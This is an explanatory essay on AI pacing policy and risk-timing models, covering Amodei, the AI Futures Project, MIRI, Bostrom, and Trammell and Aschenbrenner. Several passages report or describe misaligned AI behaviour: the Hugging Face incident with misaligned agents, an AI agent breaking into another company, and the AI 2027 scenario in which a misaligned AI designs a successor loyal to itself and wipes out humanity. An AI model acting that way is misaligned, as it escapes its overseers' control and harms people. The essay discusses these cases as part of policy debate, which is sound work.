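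In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident suggested to him what a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

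In the made-up example of three paths, researchers learned five times as fast once capability passed 60. Amodei's argument has the same form. He thinks a year of delay was worth little when models were weak and is worth a lot now.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do for supervisors whom regulators place in their offices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

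The November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
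- Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside every frontier company.
- A speed limit would restrain recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would also pace the frontier directly. Here Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

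Amodei wants federal law to let states go further and to leave companies' existing liability for harm intact. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly supports both positions. The political prospects are uncertain. Amodei's essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled until then, and that Republicans had followed President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation.

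### A year or two, or many

Amodei still rejects a pause. In the November essay, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, disagreed the next day. Lifland argues for the group that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown of many years probably requires an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and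 then trying very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

Much of this dispute is about how quickly alignment work reduces the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if nobody slows down. If each extra year of work halves it, two years cut it to 5%, and Amodei's plan achieves most of what any slowdown could. If each year removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, two years leave it at about 16%, and ten years cut it to 7%. Both sides can therefore agree that time near the frontier is valuable and still want very different amounts of it. Nobody has reliably measured the rate. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful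 operations and moderate caution will be enough.

The AI Futures Project first became widely known for *AI 2027*, a story in which AI development slows down in only one of two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast", which sets out one possible future in detail, eventually month by month. The endings diverge in late 2027, when researchers at a fictional American company find signs that the AI doing most of their research is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using the AI for fear of losing to China. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity is dead within a few years. In the other, the company gives up part of its lead, replaces the AI with models whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous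 power.

The two endings show how a delay of a few months could decide the outcome if a solution were already within reach. They aren't evidence that a delay would do so, because a scenario's writers choose what happens.

The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group calls this Plan A, and a contributor writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that its "linchpin" is a joint system of regulation with China. *A short summary of AI 2040* compares the plan to an arms-control deal under which research on aligning and controlling AI continues. The two governments would verify each other's compliance, developers would be radically open about their work, and many people would get access to AI.

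Even with ten years of delay, progress would feel fast, and it would be slow only compared with what would otherwise have happened. In the Semafor interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says "We're not exactly de-growthers" and expects that the economy might double every year under Plan A.

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty for the halt they call for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and forbids research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips to check that countries complied. The halt could last decades. The paper concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information,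 and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but it argues that racing is riskier still. Lifland would accept either this treaty or Plan A.

Soares found the July letter too soft for the same reason. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected to its references to security measures and stronger oversight, which he thought would be useless once recursive self-improvement began in earnest.

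Other members of the AI Futures Project have proposed steps the United States could take by itself in the meantime. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. After that, the government might require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Or it might forbid them to automate AI research with any model that finished training less than about nine months earlier. They would prefer a legal limit on risk, set by independent assessors, because companies could then move quickly whenever they could show that doing so was safe.

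A monthly limit on risk has to be very low if the slowdown is long. Lifland and colleagues use a limit of 1% existential risk a month as an example. A company that operated at this limit for ten years would have a 70% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (1 − 0.99^120). Spending longer in the dangerous range makes people safer only if the monthly risk falls well below 1% as they learn.

### When the gradual path fails

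Everything so far assumes that a disaster would be sudden and that slower progress would give people time to prevent it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a disaster in which people lose influence a little at a time until they can no longer get it back. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plotting by AI systems.

The argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, as well as because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and fund most of the consumer spending that accounts for about 70% of output. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits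 would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that did not.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because every institution they might use would be under the same pressure. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing workers could spend their growing wealth on changing both policy and public opinion. The early stages might also be pleasant, since incomes could rise for years through investments or government payments while people's share of economic power shrank.

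This is a serious problem for the case for slowing down, which relies on warnings. An AI agent that breaks into another company is an obvious warning, but a growing economy in which people matter slightly less each year is not. Aligning each AI system with its owner's intentions would not be enough either, since the owners would be under pressure to replace people.

Pacing might even lengthen exposure to gradual disempowerment. If governments held AI for ten years at a level where it could do most office work, employers would have that long to reorganise around it. This is a particular difficulty for Plan A, because spreading AI widely helps to stop a few people from controlling it, but wide use is also how AI would displace workers. Ten years would also give governments time to redesign taxes, welfare and voting, which a takeoff lasting months would not. A slower path therefore helps against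 gradual disempowerment if governments use the time for these reforms and not only for alignment research.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would drift into this so passively. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, describe only feedback loops in which each loss of human influence leads to another. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Expectations alone can cause a crisis, as when depositors who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects major social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI, and uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation that such AI is near.

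Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this when they discuss why people would not coordinate. They allow that people may resist, but expect competition to defeat them, because those who resist lose ground to those who don't. Jedlička is right that they do not show competition must win, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were reacting to something they expected but had not yet seen. But conflict doesn't reliably lead to good outcomes. A movement against AI might win sensible limits, or it might provoke a government into using AI to suppress it. If Jedlička is right, a long slowdown gives people more time to organise, but also more years of the fear that sets them against one another.

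## The view that progress should be fast early and slow late

Someone who wants AI progress to be slow in the dangerous range can still want it to be fast before then. Sam Altman made a case for this in a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans. AGI might come soon or late, and the takeoff that follows might be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

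### Altman's argument for starting early

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a LessWrong post, reconstructs the reasoning behind this claim in four steps. It was written without contact with OpenAI's leaders, and it tries to state the argument as strongly as possible without fully accepting it.

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because safety work and government have a better chance of keeping up.
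2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All of them were Western, most took the risks seriously, and their work needed so many chips that everyone could see who was doing it. Such a group could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied one. There was also less overhang, meaning unused computing power or ideas that would let capability jump once someone used them.
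3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to regulate products that already exist, and the public adapts to AI by using it.
4. People can survive such a path. Developers could slow down together once tests revealed a danger, and AI systems could do much of the alignment research, since checking research is easier than doing it.

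The argument depends most on the claim that an early start makes takeoff slower, because hurrying has no benefit otherwise. The post concedes that a late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, since people would have as much time during takeoff and more before it.

One reader replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can choose only whether to go faster now. The reader made up odds for two possible worlds. If takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is very hard, hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. If overhang matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without it. That is a strong case for hurrying, but all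 of the benefit comes from the world where overhang matters.

The value of time during takeoff is also uncertain. Another reader guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later, when progress catches up. By that estimate, pausing is a mistake only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. A third reader estimated this ratio at ten to one for alignment research. Nobody in the discussion had measured either quantity.

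In February 2024, amid reports that Altman was seeking huge sums to expand chip-making, another LessWrong post, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, used his plans as an objection to his argument. If an early start is safer because computing power is scarce, making many more chips makes it less safe. One could reply that progress stays smooth if developers use new chips as they arrive, since chips cause a sudden jump only if they sit unused. But Altman's argument needs takeoff to be slow as well as smooth, and more chips would let the number of automated researchers grow faster.

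The plan included a later slowdown from the start. In 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Altman's support for pacing in 2026 is consistent with that position. The hope that an early start would make agreement easy looked less realistic by 2026, because a long slowdown seemed to require China's cooperation.

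### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom (2026) arrives at a similar policy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* without relying on overhang. He considers when people should launch superintelligence if only the interests of those alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

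Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With *x* as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

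(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety work. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until

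*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Here *p* is the risk at launch and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). The left side is the risk that another year of work would remove. The right side is the chance that a person who would have survived the launch dies while waiting, with a small correction for the extra year of life people enjoy before launch.

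Suppose the risk from launching today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Another year of work lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also loses about 2% of people. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of work lowers it by 5 points and waiting loses little more than 1% of people, so the best wait is 9.4 years.

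In both cases the launch takes place at a risk of about 19%. The formula sets the risk at which to stop waiting, and the starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there. Faster safety work lowers that level. If work halves the risk every year, people should wait until it reaches about 3%. If work removes only 1% of the risk a year, they should launch at any risk below 69%, because waiting achieves so little. The longest waits therefore come from a high starting risk combined with fairly slow progress, since fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch.

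Bostrom then adds some more realistic preferences to the 20% example. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If they also value extra years less when they already expect many, the best wait is 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is 18%. None of these adjustments brings the risk close to zero.

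### The burst of safety progress

So far the model assumes that safety work is equally productive at all times. Bostrom expects it to be most productive just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can finally experiment on the system they have to make safe and can use it to help with the research. Phase 1 is the time before anyone could deploy AGI. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment, and it has four parts. Bostrom tries eight scenarios with different figures. These are the figures for the third, in which AGI is five years away:

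| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% |
| Phase 2a: first experiments on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Phase 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c: easy problems used up | 5 years | 5% |
| Phase 2d: fundamental research | No limit | 2% |

Phase 2a removes about 30% of the risk in less than four months. By the end of Phase 2b, after a pause of 1.3 years, nearly half the risk is gone. Another five years of pausing would bring the total reduction to only about 60%.

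Bostrom first works out the best pause if nobody can change the date of AGI, then lets developers shorten Phase 1 as well. The results for the same scenario are:

| Risk if launched today | Best pause if AGI takes five years | Best launch date if developers can hurry, relative to AGI's default arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 5.0 years earlier |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.7 years earlier |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years earlier |
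| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years earlier |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years later |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years later |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 5.7 years later |

With a starting risk of 20%, the ideal plan is to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch is about 10.5%. If developers instead let AGI take five years and then pause for 9.4 months, the risk is about 9.4%. The faster plan adds about one percentage point of risk but saves four and a half years, during which, on the model's assumptions, roughly a tenth of the people now alive would die.

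Bostrom accepts that technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives. He expects small changes in the length of the final pause to matter more than similar changes in the length of Phase 1.

The paper sums up its advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The slow part comes last because the model assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Deaths during the wait are a reason to shorten the whole process, but they don't explain why the delay should come at the end. If safety work removed 5% of the risk every year throughout, as many people would die during a year of waiting before AGI as during a year after it, and either year would make the launch equally safer. The model would then give no reason to move faster before AGI than after it.

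Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst but no data on its size or length. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group proposed Plan A, expects the work to take much longer. In an interview summary, Rodriguez and Cox report the view that alignment is probably solvable "but not in three months". Plan A would pause AI development once AI outperforms top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

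The case for skipping Phase 1 also depends on the burst being just as large without five years of preparation. Researchers might need those years to develop the tests and tools that make experiments on AGI useful. If the first 1.3 years of the pause removed only a quarter of the risk instead of nearly half, the hurried launch in the 20% example would have a 15% risk, and its advantage would shrink.

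### What safety tests add

A developer would not know the true risk in advance, so in another version of the model, the risk is equally likely to start at any of the seven levels in the table above. Researchers run a new test each time they have removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time, so tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

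Even a crude test can change a developer's decision about when to launch. If AGI is available immediately, the average risk just before the first test is 40%. Passing lowers it to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. The developer then decides whether to launch or keep working based on the results so far, instead of choosing a date in advance.

In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results let the developer launch sooner, and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves expected welfare in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. The gains also depend on decision-makers being willing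 to delay when a system fails a test.

### Whose lives count

Most of the criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people now alive. In the comments on the paper, Kulveit objects that even those people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, since they also want their children to flourish and the world to continue, and perhaps want to live in a world they can understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, adds that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

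Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible morality, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also points out that people who care about their children may care about their ageing parents too, which is a reason to hurry. He thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

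The advice to launch quickly depends on giving almost no weight to people who don't yet exist. One reader reran the simple waiting model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% annual progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect about 1,008 more years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch in Bostrom's first table of waiting times moved back by at least four years.

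Another reader noticed that averaging makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent, in the simple model, to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the model's risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the model, killing 97% of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 3% then had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. Most people would find that bargain monstrous. The reader argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

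Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery would make their fates very unequal and may differ morally from allowing a risky technology. This is a fair defence of the 97% figure, but the objection also applies to the later models. With a 50% starting risk and 10% annual progress, the version with more realistic preferences still favours launching at a risk of about 21%, which on the footnote's reading would mean sacrificing a fifth of humanity.

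The best launch date varies even among people now alive. The old and the sick may not survive a long wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch. A person who thinks 70 years makes a full life would prefer a later launch, because an early one could deprive the young of the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects that idea of a full life, arguing that people tire of old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

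All these calculations assume that everyone gets the benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the life-extending treatments, the average person's life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Some readers also complained that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

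Others asked why medicine could not extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider a case in which death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes available. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so its effect on the overall advice is unclear.

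### Stopping in time

The plan also requires developers to stop after racing to get there first. One reader compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible moment, and called it the "Tokyo Drift strategy" after the car-racing film.

Bostrom considers three ways to arrange a pause. In one, the leading developer uses up its own lead, which needs no new laws and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. That might be enough to cover Phase 2a, but the leader could not pause for the 1.3 years that are often optimal in the model unless its rivals paused too.

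A government could impose a longer pause on all its companies, and an international agreement could bind several countries. Both would be harder to end, and a ban in one country might not stop work elsewhere. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, Bostrom suggests a more limited deal in which both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, possibly with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Any such deal would have to survive the rivalry that the race had created. A race could therefore leave too little lead time and trust for the pause that was supposed to justify racing.

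The paper lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong:

- People might pause too early, decide that it was pointless, and refuse to pause when it mattered. If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, they might stop listening to the people who gave them.
- Research might move underground or to less careful countries. If the law exempted national security, it might move into the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater danger of coups.
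- Badly designed rules might create paperwork without reducing the risk. A recession might make people more hostile to one another, and some campaigners might turn to violence. AI companies might close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- Campaigning for a pause might convince governments that AI is strategically vital, and so intensify the race. Countries that agreed to pause might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the powers needed to enforce the agreement might make totalitarian rule easier.
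- The world would remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that capability jumped when the pause ended.
- A temporary pause might become permanent.

Bostrom compares that last danger to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. It could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each group in turn might reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades.

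The list gives no probabilities, and Bostrom notes that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research. Some of the dangers are mainly reasons to pause late. Amodei's view that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but is valuable now fits the warning about pausing too early. But cheating, evasion and military exemptions could defeat a short pause just before superintelligence as easily as a longer, earlier one.

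## The view that delay adds more risk than it removes

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes longer exposure to dangers that better AI might reduce. Some economists and philosophers consider this the central problem with slowing down. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, so waiting also carries risk.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, like the chance of nuclear war in a world of rival nuclear powers. Transition risk comes with a single step, such as switching on a superintelligence that may be misaligned. Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk", and Toby Ord called it "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020).

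Faster progress can reduce a risk that accumulates each year, but it doesn't reduce a one-time risk. If a dangerous period carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts 40 years, the total risk is about 18%. Getting through it in 20 years cuts that to about 9.5%. But if launching a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, launching it 20 years earlier leaves that chance unchanged, or raises it if those years would have been spent on safety work.

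AI can pose both. A model that helps terrorists design a virus adds to state risk for as long as they can use it and nobody has a good defence.

### Growth as a way out of danger

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built an economic model of state risk. It suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which technology is advanced enough to destroy humanity but people are not yet wealthy enough to be willing to spend much on safety. The economist Philip Trammell later joined the project.

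*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. As in the made-up example of three paths, the total risk is the sum of the yearly risk at each level times the years spent there, and the chance of surviving is e^(−total risk). Passing through every level twice as fast halves the total risk. Stopping forever at a level with any risk makes catastrophe eventually certain. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 63%. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

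This argument favors arriving sooner, but it gives little reason to prefer one shape of path over another. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 slides on *Existential Risk and Growth*, the effect on risk is ambiguous if technology runs ahead of schedule and then slows until the schedule catches up. The effect depends on whether the levels of technology reached early are more dangerous than the ones they replace.

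The argument also needs the yearly risk to fall eventually. In the fuller model it falls because people get richer. Society chooses what share of its potential consumption to keep, and gives up the rest for safety:

yearly risk ∝ A^α × x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share people keep. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

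At first people are poor enough to consume everything they produce, and the risk rises with technology. Later, they value staying alive much more than extra consumption, so they give up a growing share of what they produce for safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth makes the decline come sooner. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes, Aschenbrenner explains that this reduces the total area under the risk curve, even though the risk climbs faster at first.

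Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a risk of about 0.1% a year today, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. In their example, the risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about as much. So by the model's numbers, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from launching superintelligence by just two percentage points.

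### Where the growth argument fails

If γ is 1 or less in this model, catastrophe is certain in the long run no matter how fast growth is, because people value extra consumption too much to give up enough of it for safety. If γ is below 1, faster growth can even bring catastrophe sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. Growth also can't prevent catastrophe if α is at least as large as β, because technology then adds danger so quickly that people could stay safe only by giving up nearly all their consumption.

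This view also fails in a case closer to what supporters of pacing fear. Suppose safety policy improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, dividing the danger by four after one year, nine after two and sixteen after three. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows in proportion to time or faster. Laws that take years to pass, however fast AI improves, would behave somewhat like this.

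Transition risk changes the result again. It can be modelled as a yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time taken and multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. At ζ = 1 these effects cancel, so speed makes no difference to the total risk. At ζ = 2 the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. For AI, a value above 1 would mean that introducing two new generations of models in one year was more dangerous than introducing them over two years.

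Good policy can make fast progress safer even then. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the illustration. But this relies on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. Protective equipment doesn't work that way, because every laboratory needs its own. Alignment testing seems more like protective equipment, because developers have to test each new model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they have not studied transition risk thoroughly.

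The government in the model also chooses the best available policy, but real governments have rivals. Carl Shulman raised this objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work. A country that fears conquest may spend heavily on dangerous technology however rich it becomes, which describes the AI race fairly well.

The business newsletter 2PM goes too far in reading the paper as a case against pauses. Its *Strategy* (2026) concludes that if danger already exists, slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. The newest version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high, but AI could still be advancing faster than that. Their main result also concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas pausing frontier AI would leave people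 free to keep improving vaccines and other technologies. The 2024 paper explicitly allows for strict regulation of risky technologies, since it argues that growth reduces risk largely by making such regulation more attractive.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if speed doesn't make people safer, the benefits of AI might justify the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption, where ten is the 10% gain divided by the 1% risk.

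How long that takes depends on γ:

| γ | Years the AI should run | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit drops to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

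In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

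At γ = 2, if life today is worth 6 units, life with infinite consumption is worth only 7, so a one-in-seven risk would cancel the gain. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so halving the death rate makes a much larger risk acceptable.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because births stay the same in this model and fewer deaths make the population grow faster. Many people would see the 91% figure as a reason to distrust the model.

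Jones's first model determines how much AI to use but gives no reason to use it quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify it as the ζ = 1 case, in which the total risk is the same however fast people reach the stopping point. Jones also leaves out safety research, but acknowledges that such research could justify waiting. Houlden added safety progress in a 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma*. Results from the corrected August 2025 code show that some delay is best under certain assumptions.

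### Lives lost while people wait

The deaths that AI could prevent are the strongest part of Jones's case for taking risks, and the argument against delay that is easiest to sympathize with. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, a year's delay could mean up to 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.75% of humanity. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. The launch-date model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, over three times the present rate, so it overstates the harm of a short delay.

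Sixty-two million is an upper limit, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly every death as soon as it arrived. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) argues that AI can save lives without becoming superintelligent, citing self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If he is right, a pause limited to the most dangerous systems would delay fewer cures.

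In Jones's model, if specialised AI could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, superintelligence would add only faster growth, and at γ = 2 the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 4%. Nobody knows whether specialised AI can do this. Curing ageing may require a broader understanding of biology than any narrow system has.

### When to launch

A model that Binder published in 2021 leaves wealth and life expectancy aside and asks only how to maximise humanity's chance of survival. People face a constant background risk until they launch superintelligence, which either kills them or ends that risk. If they launch after *T* years,

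chance of survival = e^(−*dT*) × (1 − *p*)

where *d* is the yearly background risk and *p* is the risk from the launch. Safety work reduces *p* at a rate *g*, so that *p* = *p*₀ × e^(−*gT*), starting from *p*₀.

The best date follows from the same balance as in Bostrom's launch-date formula, with the background risk in place of ordinary deaths. It comes when *g* × *p* equals *d* × (1 − *p*), or

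*p* / (1 − *p*) = *d* / *g*

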